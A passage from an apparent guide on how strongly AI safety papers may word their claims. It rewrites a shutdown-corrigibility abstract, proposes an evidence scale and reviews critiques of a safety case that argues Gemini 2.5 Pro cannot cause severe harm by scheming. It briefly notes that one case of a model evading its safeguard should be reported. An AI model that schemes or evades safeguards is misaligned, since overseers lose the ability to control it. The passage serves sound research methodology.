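The sentence about candidate goals gives the assumption most likely to fail outside this game. The new version replaces the original's closing sentence about trustworthy agents with a modest hope. It omits a general warning that the results may not generalise, because readers can already see that the test covered one game and two goals.

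This abstract is about twice as long as the original. An author with room for one sentence could write: "After a person chose between two candidate goals, an agent collected misplaced coins in 72% of CoinRun levels, compared with 59% for a standard agent."

### A shutdown claim, rewritten

For Holtman's abstract, the central claim could read:

> This paper defines corrigibility as six mathematical properties, five of them from earlier work, and constructs a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function. It proves that an agent with this layer has all six properties if its universe belongs to a specified non-hostile class and the agent never makes certain prediction errors. Agents that learn can make such errors, which may weaken the layer. Strong enough hostile forces can also break it. We hope that similar layers will reduce the risk from real systems, but the proof does not show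 by how much.

The revised wording defines "corrigibility" first, so readers know it is a technical term here before they see what Holtman proved about it. It replaces "works as intended", which left readers to guess what was intended, with "has all six properties". It also drops "arbitrarily advanced", which makes readers think of future systems instead of the mathematical agent in the proof.

A theorem has no score or failure rate to report, so the "if" clause has to state the claim's limits. The new wording keeps the original abstract's limit about hostile universes and adds a condition about prediction errors. Holtman explained in the discussion that a learning agent can make these errors, while the agent in the proofs can't by definition. Real agents have to learn, so the assumption that there are no prediction errors is probably the one most likely to fail.

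The last sentence keeps Holtman's intended message about real systems but presents it as a hope. Turner could still doubt that six properties capture everything people want from a corrigible agent. That would be a disagreement about the definition, and they could discuss it without first arguing over what the abstract claimed.

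## What evidence each strength of claim needs

An author whose evidence doesn't fully support a claim can weaken the claim or collect more evidence. To choose, they need to know how much evidence each strength of claim requires. Published surveys give part of the answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, requires a strong safety claim to state what it protects, where, for how long, under which assumptions and against which adversary, if any. The claim must also list the failures that remain. If any of these is missing, the survey marks the claim as incomplete instead of guessing what the researchers meant.

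A survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), separates formal, statistical and empirical evidence. It counts robustness as evidence of safety only when the tests involve a hazard, such as a collision. A robot that can still pick up cups in poor light is robust, but this alone doesn't show it won't hit anyone.

### A proposed scale

The scale below is a proposal, not an established standard. It combines these ideas with the checks that led researchers to revise earlier claims. Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it. The costs are rough estimates.

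| Claim | Least evidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Worked in this setting" | Five training runs, a fair baseline, and the failures as well as the successes | Hours or days of computing for a small network |
| "Works in settings like this" | At least five further settings that nobody used while developing the method, with a score for each | Days or weeks, mostly spent building the settings |
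| "Works when someone tries to break it" | Adaptive tests by outsiders who have the finished method, and a test against at least one rival explanation | Weeks or months of skilled work |
| "Solves the problem" | Replication by separate teams, and success in the conditions where the problem does harm | Years, and usually several groups |

A claim that a method usually works needs five runs, because the random numbers that training starts from, known as the seed, can change the result by themselves, as they did for the "Banana" probes. If half of all runs failed, five in a row would succeed only about 3% of the time, compared with 6% for four, so five successes are reasonable evidence for the claim. An author who can do only one run can still report what "one trained agent" did.

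On the same scale, a correct proof that states its conditions supports a claim about the formal model. To claim more, researchers must find out which conditions they can drop, let others look for hidden ones, and show that real systems meet the rest. Conference acceptance doesn't show that they have done this. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments of a proof, though not every line, and not to penalise a paper for lacking experiments. This is sensible for mathematics, but a theorem about shutdown can therefore pass review before anyone has checked whether its conditions hold outside the model.

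### When one setting produces the average

A claim about "settings like this" covers a range, and an average score can hide most of that range. Oh (2026) studied this problem in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*. Researchers call a model "state of the art" when it has the best average score on a benchmark, a standard collection of tests. Readers may also assume that its lead is large, that it wins on most tasks and that its rank doesn't depend on a few of them. Oh checks each assumption with a statistic that authors can calculate from scores they already have:

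- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads on the individual tasks. Oh counts 0.2 or less as negligible.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It should be above 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase or reverse the lead. It should be above 20%.

Suppose researchers compare a new side-effect penalty with an older one in ten games. The new penalty lowers the share of damaged objects by 30 percentage points in one game and by 1 point in three others, but raises it by 2 points in the remaining six. The average reduction is 2.1 points, so the researchers could truthfully report an improvement. The effect size is 2.1 / 9.9 = 0.21, which just passes. But the win rate is only 40%, and the breakdown point is 10%, because without the game that had the 30-point reduction,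 the new penalty does worse by 1 point on average. The accurate claim is that it helped greatly in one game and slightly in three.

The breakdown point is also the reason the scale requires at least five further settings. With four, each setting is 25% of the total, so a result that depends entirely on one setting would still pass Oh's threshold.

Oh applied the three checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing each pair of models among the top 20 (or 14, where there were fewer). The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a test of general knowledge to 75% on a forecasting benchmark, and was 52% across all 1,702 pairs. On the forecasting benchmark, changing how the researchers measured errors raised the figure from 62% to 75%, with the same models and data. Adding tasks may not help. On the general knowledge test, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects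 as with all 57.

These results are not fully independent, because three of the ten leaderboards come from one project and two from another. The thresholds are also a matter of choice. Oh describes an effect size of 0.2 as a lead slightly larger than the variation between tasks, but by the formula it is only a fifth of that variation. The check is therefore more lenient than Oh's description suggests, which makes failing it more serious.

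Someone choosing a model may care only about the average, and Oh accepts that this is often reasonable, as long as authors say that they measured the average. For a safeguard, the worst setting usually matters more. A penalty that works in nine games but makes the agent destroy everything in the tenth could pass all three checks, so authors should also report the lowest score.

### Outside tests and replication

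A claim that a method works when someone tries to break it needs outside testers who are free to publish what they find, including failed attempts to break it. It also needs a test of a rival explanation for the result, because a method can withstand every attempt to lower its score without doing what its name suggests. If the claim's main verb describes something that can't be observed directly, such as "knows" or "forgets", the paper needs to test a rival explanation even when it covers only one setting.

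Authors who claim to have solved a problem first have to define what counts as a solution, including how many failures would be acceptable. A simple setting leaves out part of the problem by design, so success there can't support this claim on its own. Hardly any paper can support the claim when it is published, because other teams usually haven't had a chance to replicate the result.

### Grading the boldest sentence

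Different sentences in one document often make claims of different strengths. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

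The top claim in the argument's diagram is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is broader than the claim in the text, which is often limited to severe harm through scheming. Someone who read only the diagram might think it also covered people misusing the model. The diagram's claim is also stronger than the abstract's, which describes the models as "almost certainly incapable". Barrett and colleagues took the broad version to be deliberate, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. That makes it a claim about oversight as well, which needs its own evidence.

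Authors should therefore apply the scale to the boldest sentence in the title, abstract or main diagram, since people are likely to quote it. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, mainly analysing published documents, which gives some idea of how much work outside scrutiny takes.

### Contrast-consistent search on the scale

Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding what a language model knows, and their evidence was unusually broad for a first paper on a method. Their results on ten data sets support the claim that, in similar settings, a probe trained without correct answers can often pick the right answer. The results give weaker support to the claim that the probe beats the model's own answers, because most of that gain depends on leaving out one model.

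The evidence therefore supported "works in settings like this" for answering questions. But the paper claimed in its title to discover latent knowledge, and it did not test that claim against a rival explanation. The banana control would have provided such a test with much less work than the original experiments, whereas more data sets of the same kind would not have. Authors who want to make a stronger claim should look for the easiest test that could prove it wrong before they extend the tests it already passes.

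### Correcting a published claim

Some claims will turn out to be too strong even when their authors followed a good standard, and conference papers are hard to correct. NeurIPS allows only minor changes, and only for a short period after the conference. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction. The paper relies partly on anecdotes because there is little research on the subject.

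One of their examples is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Formally published critiques may also go unseen. A reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal, and received 2% as many citations as the original.

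Schaeffer and colleagues want major conferences to review critiques in a separate track and link each accepted one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would check that each critique is rigorous, constructive and about a central claim of an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and researchers could submit critiques of their own papers. The track would accept critiques of reproducible results as well as failed reproductions, since a reproducible result can still rest on an unrealistic assumption or a mistaken interpretation. Both problems have been common among safety claims.

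Schaeffer and colleagues concede that important refutations already appear in the main tracks, and that a special track for refutations could attract nit-picking and personal attacks. A refutation can also be wrong. Critics of one image defence, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. As protection, Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict review and a formal role for the original authors. This would probably catch some errors, but if reviewers favour critiques of influential papers, weak claims in little-known papers will remain unexamined.

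As of December 2026, no major conference appears to have adopted the proposal. NeurIPS has come closest, by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026. The challenge began in 2018 as what NeurIPS calls "a small community experiment", and in it a careful failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a confirmation. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first, and the papers do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney in December, so the track is still very small for a conference that received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

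The NeurIPS track for reproducibility studies also has a narrower purpose than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. According to the call for papers, reproducibility has to be the central focus, although studies of whether a claim generalises are welcome. Submissions must concern work published since 2025, which excludes most of the safety claims researchers have revised so far. The main track has a category for negative results, but they must be surprising. A careful refutation of a claim that experts already doubted might not qualify, even if other readers still believed it.

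### Dated notes and failure criteria

Authors can put a dated note on their own page without a conference's permission, as Redwood did with its announcement. A useful note identifies the changed sentence, gives the reason and leaves the old wording visible, so that people who cited it can see the difference. For the vase experiment, it might read: "4 March 2027: 'Prevents' in our abstract is too strong. A critic rearranged the vases, and the agent broke one in most layouts." Only people who visit that page will see the note, so authors should also add it to the preprint, the code and any announcement they control.

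Authors and critics can agree on a correction more easily if the authors say in advance what would count as failure. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. Its creators called it private without defining the word, so nobody could write a paper showing that they had broken it. The same problem arises when a method is called "safe" or "aligned" without a definition.

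Researchers in other fields often preregister a study, which means publishing their plans before collecting data. The vase paper could have included a failure criterion in the same way: "We will withdraw the claim 'reduces damage' if an outsider, given 40 hours and our code, finds a way of arranging vases that makes the agent break one in more than 20% of layouts." Authors could choose a criterion so lenient that their method is almost certain to pass, so a likely critic should agree to it before the test. A fixed criterion also protects authors, because a critic can't declare the method broken after finding one unusual layout.

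### The case against strict standards

High standards could slow early work. A new idea usually starts with one small experiment, and requiring outside attacks and replication before publication would lead to fewer new ideas. NeurIPS recognises this by telling its area chairs, who oversee the reviews, to "encourage risk". It adds that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first and that not every paper needs large experiments.

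The scale avoids most of this problem because it limits what authors claim, not what they publish. Five runs and a fair baseline are enough for a paper about one setting. For 2026, NeurIPS has introduced a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for ideas too broad to validate in a single paper. Its example is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new network design. The researchers tested the design on handwritten digits and similar images, and stated that they were not trying to explore everything it could do. "AI safety via debate" (2018) was equally cautious, and researchers were still building on it eight years later. Because both examples were successful, they show only that cautious wording doesn't always prevent an idea from succeeding.

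NeurIPS has not fully settled how much evidence early work needs. Its handbook describes Concept & Feasibility papers as having "preliminary results", while its reviewing guidelines require claims to be strongly supported and leave partially supported ideas to workshops. An author can satisfy both documents by making a narrow claim about the experiment and presenting the larger idea as a hope.

The objection that strict standards favour well-funded groups is harder to answer. A company can train a large model five times and pay outsiders to attack it, while a doctoral student often can't. Some of the evidence costs little, including Oh's three checks and most control experiments on small networks. A student can also release the code so that others can run the stronger tests, but nobody is obliged to. A sound method from a small group could therefore stay at "worked in this setting" for years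 while a company's weaker method gets a higher grade, so a low grade may only mean that nobody has paid for more tests. Funders could reduce this problem by paying for outside tests of promising work, whoever produced it.

Strict standards may also discourage researchers from reporting promising ideas. Oh argues that authors who word their conclusions cautiously are at a disadvantage if their competitors don't, and that only conferences can fix this, by applying the same rule to everyone. Oh points to medicine as a model. Its CONSORT checklist sets out what authors must disclose about a trial, and its GRADE system rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. But such rules have limits, since medicine has had CONSORT for decades and a review of physiotherapy trials with robots still found spin in 97% of them.

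The separation in GRADE addresses the worry, particularly serious in safety research, that people may have to act before good evidence exists. A developer can reasonably use a safeguard that has worked in only one setting if the alternative is no safeguard. But under the scale, the developer cannot tell others that the safeguard is known to work elsewhere.

Warnings need a different standard of evidence. One reproducible case of a model evading its safeguard shows that evasion is possible, and researchers should report it without waiting for five runs in five further settings. They need that further evidence only to claim that such evasion is common.
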